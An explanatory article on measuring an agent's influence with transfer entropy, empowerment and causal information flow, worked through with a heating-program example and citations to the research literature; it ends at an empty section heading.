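# Measuring an agent's influence with causal information flow, transfer entropy and empowerment

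## What the three measures quantify: the background in information theory and causal graphs

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures information in bits. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 to analyse communication over noisy channels, and researchers in physics, biology and robotics have since used it to measure how much one part of a system affects another. That part may be an agent, meaning anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program. Transfer entropy, empowerment and causal information flow are three measures from this work that quantify an agent's influence.

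A program runs the heating of an office building for a winter. It switches the boiler on and off thousands of times, and meanwhile the rooms warm and cool, ice forms on the pavement outside and the gas bill goes up. The owner wants a number for how much of this the program caused, perhaps to judge the program or to subtract the number from its reward as a penalty for side effects. A list of everything that changed after the program acted is not enough, because the weather and the tenants who opened windows caused some of those changes too.

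Transfer entropy measures how much a record of the program's actions improves a forecast of what happens next. Empowerment measures how much difference the program could make with the actions open to it. Causal information flow measures how much outcomes vary when somebody overrides the program and sets the boiler from outside. All three are measured in bits, but they are different quantities and can give different values for the same building.

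### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) also describes it as the average surprise at the observation. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right.

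Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a boiler is on half the time, at random, and a faulty indicator lamp shows its true state nine times in ten. Uncertainty about the boiler is 1 bit before checking the lamp and 0.47 bits after, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is always symmetric, so learning the lamp's state from the boiler gives the same 0.53 bits. It therefore cannot show whether the boiler drives the lamp or the lamp drives the boiler.

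Conditional mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another to someone who already knows a third. For example, suppose a staircase has a switch at each end and a lamp that lights when the switches are in different positions. If people leave both switches in random positions, the lower switch reveals 0 bits about the lamp on its own, but 1 bit to someone who can see the upper switch. *Information Flows?* (2015), a critique of transfer entropy, gives an equivalent example with two time series, in which the past of one reveals 0 bits about the present value of the other on its own, but 1 bit to someone who also knows the other's past. Information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone is called synergy. Conditioning can also remove shared information, if the third variable accounts for everything the other two have in common.

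Channel capacity is the largest mutual information a channel can carry, over all ways of choosing its input. It therefore depends only on the channel, while the mutual information in actual use also depends on how often each input is chosen. For example, an alarm button that never fails carries about 0.08 bits a day if somebody presses it on one day in a hundred, because the bell is nearly always silent, as expected. Its capacity is 1 bit a day, which it would reach if somebody pressed it on half of all days at random.

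### Causal graphs, interventions and confounders

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework behind the causal side of the subject. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Each node has a mechanism, a rule that gives the probability of each of the node's values for any values of its direct causes. An intervention, written do(x), replaces one node's mechanism with a fixed value x and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, if the owner unplugs the boiler, it stops responding to the program, but the rooms still respond to the boiler.

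Seeing that the boiler is off and switching it off can therefore lead to different conclusions. This happens when there is a confounder, a common cause that makes an action and an outcome correlate although neither affects the other. Suppose it freezes on half of all nights, and on exactly those nights the program runs the boiler and ice forms on the pavement. Boiler and ice then share 1 bit of mutual information, the most that two yes-or-no variables can share. Somebody who already knows the weather learns nothing more about the ice from the boiler. If the owner instead sets the boiler by tossing a coin, ice still forms on the same nights, so boiler and ice share 0 bits under this intervention. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) analyze this structure using a random bit that two other nodes copy, and they get 1 bit of correlation between the copies and 0 bits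 of causation.

Strong influence can also exist without correlation. Suppose the program keeps the rooms at 20 degrees on both freezing and mild nights. Room temperature then never varies, so it shares 0 bits with any other variable, and an owner who relied on mutual information from the record would conclude that the program has no effect. If the coin sets the boiler instead, the rooms are cold on a freezing night with the boiler off, too hot on a mild night with the boiler on, and at the right temperature in the other two cases. The boiler's setting can be inferred from the temperature half the time, and the temperature provides no information about it the other half, so the two share half a bit.

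A record supplies probabilities only for combinations that occur in it. Ay and Polani point out that intervened probabilities are defined for every setting, including ones that never occurred, because they come from the mechanisms. Finding them therefore requires knowing the mechanisms, running the experiment, or having a record and a causal graph that allow the calculation without an experiment.

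The causal graph for an agent takes a standard form. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), use three variables: the agent's sensor reading, its action, and the rest of the system. The rest of the system produces the sensor reading, the agent picks its action based on that reading, and the action and the rest of the system together produce the system's next state. Salge and colleagues also describe a version with a memory, which lets past readings affect present actions. Because the graph cannot contain loops, each time step gets its own copy of the nodes, and the arrows run forward in time.

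In its simplest form, the loop runs from state to action to next state. The state influences the action, and it also influences the next state directly, as a cold building tends to stay cold whatever the boiler does. The state can therefore confound the relationship between any action and its apparent result. This problem affects any agent that reacts to its surroundings, and it is severe for a competent agent, whose actions track the state closely. An agent that picked its actions by coin toss would avoid the problem, because the state would not influence its actions.

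### Dependence, production and single events

Philosophers distinguish two notions of causation that everyday speech does not separate. Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), calls them dependence and production. An outcome depends on an event if it would not have happened without the event. An event produces an outcome if a process runs from the event and brings the outcome about. In Hall's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw produced the shattering, but the shattering did not depend on it, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Dependence can also occur without production. If Billy is absent and a friend holds back a passer-by who was about to catch Suzy's rock, the shattering depends on the friend, although no process runs from the friend to the bottle. Hall concludes that no single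 analysis can cover both notions. Others try to reunite them. Gallow, in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, builds a theory in which causation is a generalised form of production, and Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes one underlying causal reality with two levels of talk about it. Whichever view is right, a measure of influence can miss production. If Billy always throws and nobody records when the bottle shatters, forcing Suzy to throw or not to throw does not change the recorded outcome, so her measured influence on the bottle is 0 bits even when her rock shatters it.

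Suzy's throw raises another difficulty because it is a single event, and all three measures, in their usual form, are averages over many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) separates claims about particular events, such as a drought that caused a famine, from claims about variables, such as how much watering a plant influences its height. The three measures usually concern variables, and their averages can hide large differences between cases. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) computed transfer entropy between neighbouring cells of a cellular automaton, a row of two-state cells that all update by one fixed rule. The average was 0.08 bits per step, but the value at individual cells and moments went as high as 7.93 bits, and the strong values lay along patterns that travel across the row.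 The average is therefore useful to an owner who asks about the winter as a whole, but not to one who asks about the night the pipe burst.

### Where the three measures came from

Transfer entropy measures, in bits, how much the past of one process improves the prediction of another beyond what the second process's own past provides. Thomas Schreiber proposed it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) to find out which of two coupled time series drives the other. Despite its name, it is a conditional mutual information rather than an entropy, as *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) notes. Earlier researchers had computed mutual information with a time delay on one of the series. Schreiber objected that a delay does not separate information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common history or a common input. In one of his simulations,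 a chain of coupled units settles into a regular alternation. Neighbouring units then share 1 bit of mutual information, but their transfer entropy is zero because nothing passes between them any longer.

Schreiber also applied transfer entropy to the heart rate and breath rate of a sleeping patient with apnoea. The delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a considerable range of measurement scales. He added that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger. When a common driver is known, he proposes conditioning on it, which is possible only if it was recorded.

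Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's possible actions to its later states or observations. Klyubin and colleagues proposed it in 2005 as a general measure of how much control an agent has. They wanted a drive that would suit any animal or robot without a goal designed for each case, an aim they also set out that year in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. A bacterium has more options when there is sugar around it, as does a chimpanzee with high rank in its troop or a person with money in the bank. In the board game Othello, players do better, other things equal, when they have more available moves. Channel capacity measures control better than a count of actions does, because it accounts for two actions having the same result and for one action having several possible results. In the original definition, only effects that reach the agent's own sensors count. A person who makes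 a neuron fire but never perceives any result gains no empowerment from it, even if a neurosurgeon can see it fire.

Klyubin and colleagues regard channel capacity as causal because it assumes complete control over the input, which gives it a direction that mutual information lacks. This holds as long as the probabilities that describe the channel are themselves causal. According to Salge and colleagues, those probabilities can be estimated from recorded actions and sensor readings only if one can rule out a common cause and any influence of the readings on the actions. They also stress that empowerment measures potential influence, so an agent may have high empowerment and do nothing.

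Causal information flow is the mutual information between a cause and an effect when the cause is set by intervention. Nihat Ay and Polani proposed it as a measure of the strength of causal effects in a preprint of May 2006, which *Advances in Complex Systems* published in 2008. They start from an analogy with hydrologists, who find out where a river's water goes by adding a dye that the river does not normally contain and looking for it downstream. One could likewise inject random noise into a system and look for traces of it elsewhere, but information is not additive as water is, so a little injected noise does not reveal how much information flows in the undisturbed system. Ay and Polani therefore use interventions on a causal graph instead.

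In one of their examples, two cells start in opposite states, 0 and 1, and swap states at every step because each copies the other. In a second system, each cell flips its own state regardless of its neighbour. Both systems produce the same sequence of states. Transfer entropy is 0 bits in both, because each cell's past fully predicts its future. Causal information flow is 1 bit between the cells that copy each other and 0 bits between the cells that flip their own states.

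Causal information flow and empowerment are closely related. Salge and colleagues explain that both concern the same intervened channel, and that empowerment is the largest flow any choice of actions could induce. Transfer entropy is less closely related to them. Lizier and Prokopenko describe it as measuring how much knowing the source helps to predict the destination, whereas causal flow measures how much changing the source alters the destination.

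| Measure | Data | Actions | Average or single event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | Observed | Actual | Average over a record; a local version gives a value for each time step |
| Empowerment | Intervened | Potential | Average over outcomes under the best mix of actions, for one starting state or many |
| Causal information flow | Intervened | Actual, weighted by how often the agent takes each | Average over interventions; a local version gives a value for each case |

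## Computing causal information flow by intervening on the agent's actions

The calculation of causal information flow has five steps.

1. Draw the causal graph, with a separate node for each variable at each time step.
2. Choose the cause A (an action or a sequence of actions), the effect Y, and the imposed set S, which contains the variables that intervention will hold fixed. S may be empty, and it must not include A or Y.
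3. Find p(y | do(a, s)), the probability of outcome y when somebody sets the action to a and the imposed variables to s.
4. Find p(s), which is how often the imposed variables take the values s when nobody intervenes, and p(a | do(s)), which is how often the agent chooses a when somebody sets them to s.
5. Put these probabilities into the formula from Ay and Polani:

I(A→Y | do(S)) = Σ p(s) p(a | do(s)) p(y | do(a, s)) log₂ [ p(y | do(a, s)) / Σ_a′ p(a′ | do(s)) p(y | do(a′, s)) ]

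The outer sum runs over all values of s, a and y. The fraction's numerator is the prediction of the outcome by someone who knows which action the intervention set, and its denominator is the prediction by someone who knows only the imposed values and how often the agent chooses each action. The logarithm is therefore the number of bits by which knowing the action makes the outcome less surprising. The three probabilities in front of the logarithm average these values, so that common situations and common actions count for more.

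In the heating example, suppose it freezes on half of all nights, and an imperfect program runs the boiler on three in four freezing nights and one in four mild nights. As before, the rooms are at the right temperature if the boiler suits the weather, and too cold or too hot otherwise. With nothing imposed, each boiler setting has a weight of one half, as in the earlier coin toss, so the flow is again 0.5 bits. In the formula, the right temperature contributes 0 bits because it is equally likely under both settings. A hot or cold room has a probability of 1/2 under the setting that can produce it and 1/4 overall, so it contributes 1 bit, and such rooms occur half the time. The mutual information in the program's own record is only 0.25 bits, because the program reacts to the weather, which hides part of the boiler's effect.

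### How the imposed set changes the result

An imposed variable stops responding to its causes, so no influence can pass through it. If S is empty, every other variable responds as usual, and the flow measures total influence along all routes from A to Y. If S contains every variable except A and Y, only a direct arrow from A to Y can carry influence, so the flow measures direct influence. For instance, suppose a boiler heats the rooms, and tenants who get too hot open their windows. The total flow from the boiler to the room temperature includes the cooling through the windows, and locking the windows in place removes that contribution. Lizier and Prokopenko note that imposing only Y's other direct causes, including its own past states if they affect it, is enough to isolate direct influence.

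The agent's later actions are variables too. If somebody forces the boiler off at midnight, the program may switch it back on at one o'clock. With S empty, this correction reduces the measured influence of the midnight action on the temperature at breakfast. One can measure the influence of a whole night's behaviour by taking the entire sequence of actions as A.

Ay and Polani give an example in which imposing a variable lowers the flow. A source produces two bits. A receiver copies the first bit directly and gets the second through an intermediate node. With nothing imposed, the flow from source to receiver equals the source's entropy, which is 2 bits if the two bits are independent and fair. Imposing the intermediate node blocks the second bit, so the flow falls to 1 bit, the entropy of the first bit.

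Imposing a variable can also raise the flow. In Ay and Polani's diamond example, a source produces a random bit, two nodes copy it, and a fourth node takes the exclusive-or of the copies, outputting 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The copies always agree, so the output is always 0 and shares no mutual information with the source, even given the value of one copy. Setting the source changes both copies together and leaves the output at 0, so the flow is 0 bits when no other variable is imposed. Setting one copy to 0 makes the output equal to the other copy, and hence to the source. Setting it to 1 makes the output the opposite of the source. In both cases the source can be worked out from the output, so the flow is 1 bit.

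Imposing another variable can increase a causal information flow, an effect Ay and Polani connect to synergy. In the heating program, the flow from the boiler to the rooms rises from 0.5 to 0.81 bits when the weather is imposed, because anyone who knows the weather can tell from the temperature whether the boiler ran. The weather does not lie on any route from the boiler to the rooms, so this is not a difference between total and direct flow. A flow value therefore means little unless the set of imposed variables is stated.

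### What a zero or positive flow proves

Ay and Polani's main theorem links the measure to the causal graph. They call Y causally independent of A, imposing S, if setting A doesn't change the probabilities of Y once S has been set. This must hold for every setting, including those that never occur in practice. The theorem states that all directed paths from A to Y pass through S if and only if Y is causally independent of A, imposing S, in every model with that graph, where a model is a choice of mechanism for each node.

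It follows that if no directed path from the action to the outcome avoids the imposed variables S, the flow is 0 bits whatever the mechanisms are. If the probabilities in the formula are interventional, a positive flow therefore guarantees that at least one directed path avoids S, and confounders alone cannot produce it.

A flow of zero, however, does not guarantee that S blocks every path. If a path avoids S, the theorem guarantees only that some mechanisms would transmit an influence along it. The proof constructs them by making each node on the path copy the one before. Other mechanisms may cancel the influence. In the diamond, for example, two paths lead from the source to the output, but the flow with nothing imposed is 0.

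The weights can also hide an influence. Zero flow implies causal independence if every setting of S has a positive probability and the agent has a positive probability of taking each action under each setting. Ay and Polani state only the first condition, but the second is also needed because the formula gives no weight to actions that the agent never takes. If the weather alone decides whether the boiler runs, imposing the weather leaves the program only one possible action. The flow is then 0 bits, although the boiler still heats the rooms.

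### Finding the probabilities without an experiment

The most direct way to find the interventional probabilities is to override the agent's actions many times and count the outcomes. This is easy in a simulator but may be costly or dangerous in a real building.

Someone who knows the mechanisms can calculate the probabilities instead. For each setting of a and s, they multiply the probabilities given by the mechanisms of all the nodes that the intervention does not set, then sum over those nodes that are not part of Y. This calculation is unnecessary in a chain where each variable depends only on the one before it. Ay and Polani show that the flow between two stretches of such a chain equals their ordinary mutual information.

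Back-door adjustment, a method from Pearl's framework, needs only a record and a causal graph. It requires a set of recorded variables U that meets two conditions. No variable in U may be an effect of the action, and U must block every path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. These are the paths along which confounders act. The interventional probability is then

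p(y | do(a)) = Σ_u p(y | a, u) p(u).

In words, we find how often the outcome follows the action among cases with the same u, then average these frequencies, weighting each by how common its u is overall.

The causal information flow from the boiler to the ice on the pavement is 0 bits, even though the two are correlated. In the imperfect program's record, there is ice on 75% of the nights with the boiler on and on 25% of the others. But there is always ice on freezing nights and never on mild ones, whether or not the boiler is on. Since half of all nights are freezing, the adjusted probability of ice is one half for both boiler settings.

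The adjustment fails if some of the combinations it needs never occur. A perfect program never leaves the boiler off on a freezing night, so its record can't be used to estimate what would happen if it did. Lizier and Prokopenko met this problem in their cellular automaton, where each cell responds to itself and its two nearest neighbours. Using observations alone, they measured an average flow of 0.523 bits from a cell to its neighbour on the right. But when they allowed for possible influence from cells two places away, they had to impose more cells, and the automaton never produced all the combinations this required. They had to use their knowledge of the update rule instead, which correctly gave no flow across two cells.

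A longer record does not help if the missing combinations are impossible in normal operation, as Ay and Polani's example of mediated flow shows. Two nodes copy a random bit, as in the diamond, but the fourth node now repeats the first copy. The flow from the first copy to the fourth node, with the second copy imposed, is 1 bit. In another version, the fourth node repeats the first copy only if the two copies agree, and outputs a fair random bit if they differ. Since the copies always agree in normal operation, both versions produce the same record.

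The flow in the coin-tossing version is only about 0.31 bits. Suppose somebody sets the second copy to 0. If the first copy is 0, the fourth node outputs 0, and if the first copy is 1, it outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Overall it outputs 0 three times in four, which is an uncertainty of 0.81 bits. Learning the first copy reduces this to an average of 0.5 bits, a difference of 0.31 bits. Nobody could have told from the record whether the flow was 0.31 bits or 1 bit. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) makes the general point that observational data cannot show how a mechanism responds to inputs that never occur, even if the causal graph is known.

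### Objections and alternative measures

Ay, one of the measure's inventors, later objected in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) that interventions disturb the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes the undisturbed system. He also points out that the flow need not obey the chain rule, under which the mutual information that two sources provide together equals what the first provides alone plus what the second adds to it.

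The diamond illustrates both problems. The flow from the source can be 1 bit even though the output never changes in normal operation. The two copies together have a flow of 0 bits to the output, but one copy has a flow of 0 bits alone and the other has a flow of 1 bit when the first is imposed, so the separate flows add up to more than the joint flow.

The disturbance is not a serious fault if we want to know what difference an agent's actions make, because we have to compare them with other actions to find out. If the mechanisms are known, we can also calculate the effects of interventions without disturbing anything. The lack of a chain rule is a real limitation, because it prevents us from using the flow to divide influence among several agents into shares that add up.

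Ay's alternative uses ordinary conditioning, restricted to the information that a mechanism uses. Suppose an output copies one input and ignores another, and the two inputs always agree. The usual chain rule, applied to the ignored input first, assigns that input the whole bit and the copied input nothing. Ay first groups values of an input that lead to the same output probabilities for every value of the other input. Both values of the ignored input fall into one group, so it gets 0 bits and the copied input gets 1 bit.

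This measure obeys the chain rule, but Ay defines it only for several inputs to a single output and leaves general networks to future work. It comes in two forms that can give very different values. If the output is the sum of its inputs, one form gives the ordinary conditional mutual information, and the other gives 0 bits until all the inputs are included. Both forms still require knowing how the mechanism would respond to combinations of inputs that never occur.

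Janzing and colleagues start from five postulates about the strength of arrows in a causal graph:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, removing it leaves a graph that still fits the data.
- If the graph consists of a single arrow from X to Y, its strength is their mutual information.
- The strength of an arrow into Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint probabilities of those causes.
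- The strength of the arrow from X to Y is at least their conditional mutual information given Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

Causal information flow violates some of these requirements. Let Y be the exclusive-or of X and a fair coin Z that is independent of X. The flow from X to Y with nothing imposed is 0 bits, although X determines Y once Z is known. Imposing Z solves this problem but creates another, because the flow then depends on whether Z influences X or X influences Z, even if the joint probabilities are the same.

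To compute their own measure, causal strength, they cut the arrow from X to Y, so that Y receives a random value drawn with X's usual frequencies instead of X's actual value. Causal strength is the relative entropy between the original system and the cut one, which measures in bits how much their probabilities differ. They give the example of a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who also request it more often. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random.

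Janzing and colleagues do not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates, and their last postulate makes causal strength unsuitable for measuring total influence. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) considers a birth control pill that raises the risk of thrombosis directly and lowers it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancel exactly, taking the pill does not change the risk. The causal strength of all the arrows together is still positive, because the individual arrows have positive strengths. Causal information flow with nothing imposed is 0 bits, which is correct for the total effect.

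Schamberg and colleagues also criticise causal information flow for having no counterpart to Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects. A natural direct effect is the change in the outcome if the action changes but the intermediate variables keep the values they had under the old action. A natural indirect effect is the change if only the intermediate variables respond. An imposed set can hold an intermediate variable at a chosen value, but it cannot give the variable the value that another action would have produced. Subtracting direct from total flow does not recover the indirect effect either. In the example of the source with two bits, if the bits are always equal, total and direct flow are both 1 bit, so their difference is 0 even though the intermediate node also delivers a bit.

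Another criticism is that the measure gives little weight to rare causes, even when their effects are large. Winning the lottery greatly affects a person's spending, but almost nobody wins, so the mutual information between winning and spending is close to 0 bits. Similarly, if an agent running a building's heating mistakenly drains the pipes and floods the building on one night in a thousand, the flow from that action is at most about 0.011 bits a night, however bad the flood is. Schamberg and colleagues therefore define measures for specific values of a cause. They used these measures to study how El Niño and its opposite phase affect temperatures in the Pacific Northwest, and found that the effects are asymmetric.

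Lizier and Prokopenko's local version of causal information flow, which is the logarithm in the formula for one particular action and outcome, also helps here. It gives about 10 bits for the night of the flood if nothing else causes floods. Averaging these values over a record does not generally give the flow, because the record can lack combinations that the interventional average includes.

The flow from a variable also includes information that the variable merely passes on. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a train that is late because it waited for another late train, and then delays a third. The flow from the second train's delay to the third's includes the delay that the second inherited from the first. Likewise, the flow from the actions of an agent that follows instructions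 would include everything that the instructions determined. Imposing the upstream variables removes the inherited part, but the choice of which variables to impose can then change abruptly. In an exclusive-or example, the flow drops from 1 bit to 0 when a very weak upstream arrow disappears and one stops imposing the variable it came from.

An alternative measure, intrinsic causal contribution, counts only the randomness that each variable adds itself. Computing it requires a more detailed model than a causal graph with probabilities, because two models that produce the same data can give different contributions.

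Causal information gain, introduced in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023), is a different generalisation of mutual information. It measures how much intervening on a cause reduces uncertainty about an outcome. It equals the entropy of the outcome before any intervention minus the average entropy that remains after setting the cause, where the user chooses how often to set each value. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) uses it as a component of a method for simplifying causal variables.

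Causal information flow subtracts the same remaining entropy, but from the outcome's entropy when the cause is set at random. That entropy can be higher or lower than the outcome's entropy before any intervention. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) shows that causal information gain can therefore be negative, unlike the flow. The gain obeys a chain rule for several effects of one cause. It can also be larger for a distant effect than for the intermediate variable through which the influence passes. In one of the paper's examples, setting a cause leaves the intermediate variable uncertain between two values that both lead to the same final outcome, and the gain is 0.5 bits for the intermediate variable and 1 bit for the final one.

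These measures give very different values for a competent agent, such as the perfect heating program from earlier, which keeps the rooms at the right temperature every night. The table shows the boiler's influence on the temperature under each measure. For causal information gain, a fair coin flip determines the boiler's setting.

| Measure | Bits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information in the record | 0 | The temperature never varies |
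| Causal information flow, nothing imposed | 0.5 | Setting the boiler by coin toss makes the rooms cold or hot half the time, which reveals the setting |
| Causal information flow, weather imposed | 0 | The weather leaves the program only one action |
| Ay's 2020 measure | 0 | The shares of boiler and weather add up to their joint mutual information with the temperature, which is 0 |
| Causal strength | 1 | With random boiler settings, the rooms would be right only half the time in either kind of weather |
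| Intrinsic causal contribution | 0 | The program adds no randomness of its own |
| Causal information gain | −1 | Overriding the program makes a constant temperature uncertain |

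## Computing transfer entropy from a record of the agent's behaviour

Transfer entropy requires no intervention and no causal graph, only a record of the agent's actions and of the outcomes that followed. Its definition is

T(A→Y) = I(Y_next ; A_past | Y_past).

This is what the agent's past actions, including the latest one, add to a forecast based on past outcomes. Written out, it is

T(A→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, a) log₂ [ p(y′ | y, a) / p(y′ | y) ],

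where y′ is the next outcome, y the recent history of outcomes and a the recent history of actions.

Suppose a program tosses a coin every hour to decide whether to run a boiler, and a sensor records whether the room is warm or cold. An hour of heating always leaves the room warm. Without heating, a cold room stays cold and a warm room turns cold half the time. In a long record, a warm room is still warm an hour later three-quarters of the time, and a cold room becomes warm half the time. Given the current reading, the average uncertainty about the next one is 0.87 bits. Someone who also knows the boiler's setting is uncertain only when a warm room goes unheated, which happens in a third of all hours, so the average falls to 0.33 bits. The transfer entropy is the difference, 0.54 bits an hour.

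Suppose the program runs the boiler exactly when the room is cold. The room's temperature then determines the boiler's setting, so the transfer entropy is 0 bits, although the boiler heats the room as well as before. If somebody set the boiler at random for an hour, with the same overall chance that it is on, the causal information flow to the next reading would be 0.38 bits with nothing else imposed. Transfer entropy measures only the part of an agent's behaviour that past outcomes do not predict, so it can be very low for an agent that reacts reliably to its surroundings.

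### The four choices

Anyone who computes transfer entropy has to make four choices, and the result depends on all of them.

1. Choose the time step. Transfer entropy leaves out any effect that arrives within the same step as the action. If the boiler warms the room in ten minutes and the record has one row per hour, much of the influence may not count. Shorter steps avoid this, but slow effects then need longer histories.
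2. Choose how many past outcomes and how many past actions to include. Schreiber suggests using either equally many of both or only the latest action, and usually prefers the latter because it needs less computing. Every additional yes-or-no reading doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten past outcomes, ten past actions and the next outcome have about two million, while a winter has only about 4,000 hours.
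3. Choose which other recorded processes to condition on, such as the weather.
4. Choose an estimator. If the variables have few values, one can count how often each combination occurs and put the frequencies into the formula. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, report that the typical error of such counting estimates shrinks with the square root of the record's length.

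Transfer entropy is harder to estimate for continuous variables such as temperature. Sorting the readings into bins is simple, but Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, warn that such estimates often fail to converge to the correct value. Schreiber instead estimates the probability of a state from the share of recorded moments that lie within a chosen distance of it. A report of the result should include that distance. If one continuous variable determines another exactly, transfer entropy grows without limit as the resolution becomes finer. Raw estimates are also biased, so *Identification of pressure points in modern power systems using transfer entropy* (2025) compares each one with the values expected when there is no transfer.

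### Granger causality

Granger causality, an older measure from econometrics, rests on the same idea. It compares two linear regressions that forecast the outcome, one using only the outcome's past and the other also using the agent's past. The usual measure is the natural logarithm of the first regression's error variance divided by the second's.

Barnett and colleagues proved that Granger causality is exactly twice the transfer entropy if all the variables are jointly Gaussian (they follow a multivariate bell curve) and both measures use natural logarithms. Natural logarithms give information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For example, if adding the boiler's history to a temperature forecast halves the forecast's error variance, Granger causality is 0.69 and transfer entropy is 0.35 nats, or 0.5 bits. For Gaussian variables, one can therefore compute transfer entropy from two regressions.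 Testing whether it differs from zero is also easy, because statisticians know how the Granger estimate varies by chance.

When the data are not Gaussian, a non-zero Granger causality implies a non-zero transfer entropy, but the reverse does not hold, because linear regressions miss some relationships. Barnett and colleagues also say that neither measure identifies physical causes without an intervention.

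Both measures can understate how strongly a source drives an outcome. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) compares two quantities for linear systems. One is the relative increase in forecast error when the source is left out. The other is how strongly the outcome responds, relative to the noise, when the source fluctuates by a typical amount. With two variables, the increase in forecast error equals the response multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the source and the current outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, the increase is therefore 81% smaller than the response. The boiler that runs exactly when the room is cold is a more extreme case of the same effect.

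Conditioning on more variables can only widen this gap. Cattafesta and colleagues analysed brain scans of ten people, covering 80 regions. The Granger measure was 39.4% below the response when they conditioned only on the receiving region, and 73.0% below when they also conditioned on all the other regions. They calculated the response from a model fitted to the same scans, without stimulating any brains, so the percentages show how much conditioning removes but not how far either number is from the true causal effect.

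### What history length changes

Suppose a timer repeatedly runs the boiler for two hours and then leaves it off for two hours. The room is warm in any hour that follows an hour of heating and cold in any other. If the history contains only the latest room reading, the next reading is uncertain by 1 bit, because a warm room is equally likely to stay warm or turn cold, and a cold room is equally likely to stay cold or turn warm. The boiler's setting removes this uncertainty, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit. If the history contains the last two readings, they show where the room is in its four-hour cycle, so the next reading is already certain and the transfer entropy is 0 bits.

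Both values are correct, but they measure different things. Transfer entropy measures prediction, and it should be 0 here because somebody who knows the room's pattern learns nothing more from the boiler. But if somebody set the boiler by coin toss, the room would follow it, so the causal information flow would be 1 bit.

Short histories are not always better for finding causes. In another building, the district heating warms and cools the rooms in the same four-hour rhythm, and the program controls only a small fan, which it runs whenever the room was cold an hour earlier. The fan's record is identical to the boiler's, so the transfer entropy is again 1 bit with one past reading and 0 bits with two. Here 0 bits is also the right answer about causes, because the fan has no effect on the temperature.

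To measure prediction, Lizier and Prokopenko recommend making the outcome's history as long as possible, so that transfer entropy excludes anything the outcome's own past explains. For stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time, the value approaches a limit as the histories grow, which *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) calls the transfer entropy rate. To approximate causal influence, Lizier and Prokopenko instead recommend including only the past outcomes that directly cause the next one, and also conditioning on all its other direct causes. In a cellular automaton, this brought transfer entropy very close to causal information flow.

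The rule works in both buildings. In one, the boiler alone determines the next temperature, so the history should contain no past readings, and the transfer entropy is 1 bit. In the other, the temperature follows its own cycle, so the history should contain two readings, and the transfer entropy is 0 bits. But applying the rule requires knowing the causes, which the analyst is often trying to find out.

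### Conditioning on other processes

Conditional transfer entropy adds the past of other recorded processes Z to what the forecaster already knows:

T(A→Y | Z) = I(Y_next ; A_past | Y_past, Z_past).

When transfer entropy is conditioned on Z, and Z contains all the outcome's other causes, Lizier and Prokopenko call it complete transfer entropy. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) calls the conditioned measure causation entropy, and calculates both it and ordinary transfer entropy for tree-shaped networks, in which several nodes can share a driver. In these networks, ordinary transfer entropy indicates many links that don't exist, but causation entropy identifies the correct ones.

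The imperfect heating program from the previous section runs the boiler more often on freezing nights, when ice also forms. If each night's weather is independent of the last, the transfer entropy from the boiler to the morning's ice is 0.19 bits, although the boiler has no effect on the ice. Conditioning on the evening's frost reading reduces the transfer entropy to 0 bits.

Conditioning can also remove real influence from the score. If a boiler warms the rooms only through the radiators, conditioning on the radiators' temperature can reduce the boiler's score to 0. The choice of Z determines whether indirect influence counts, as the choice of the imposed set does in causal information flow.

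In *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation*, Tian, Hou and colleagues (2022) write transfer entropy, conditional transfer entropy and causal information flow as conditional mutual informations of the same form. Both versions of transfer entropy use observed probabilities, while causal information flow uses interventional ones. Conditional transfer entropy approximates causal information flow if Z, the set of variables it conditions on, is chosen so that the observed and interventional probabilities match.

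Like back-door adjustment, transfer entropy can give a wrong result when combinations are missing from the record. In an example from Lizier and Prokopenko, a short circuit starts a fire only when inflammable material is nearby. Transfer entropy cannot detect this link if the record contains no short circuits near inflammable material.

### Two exclusive-or examples

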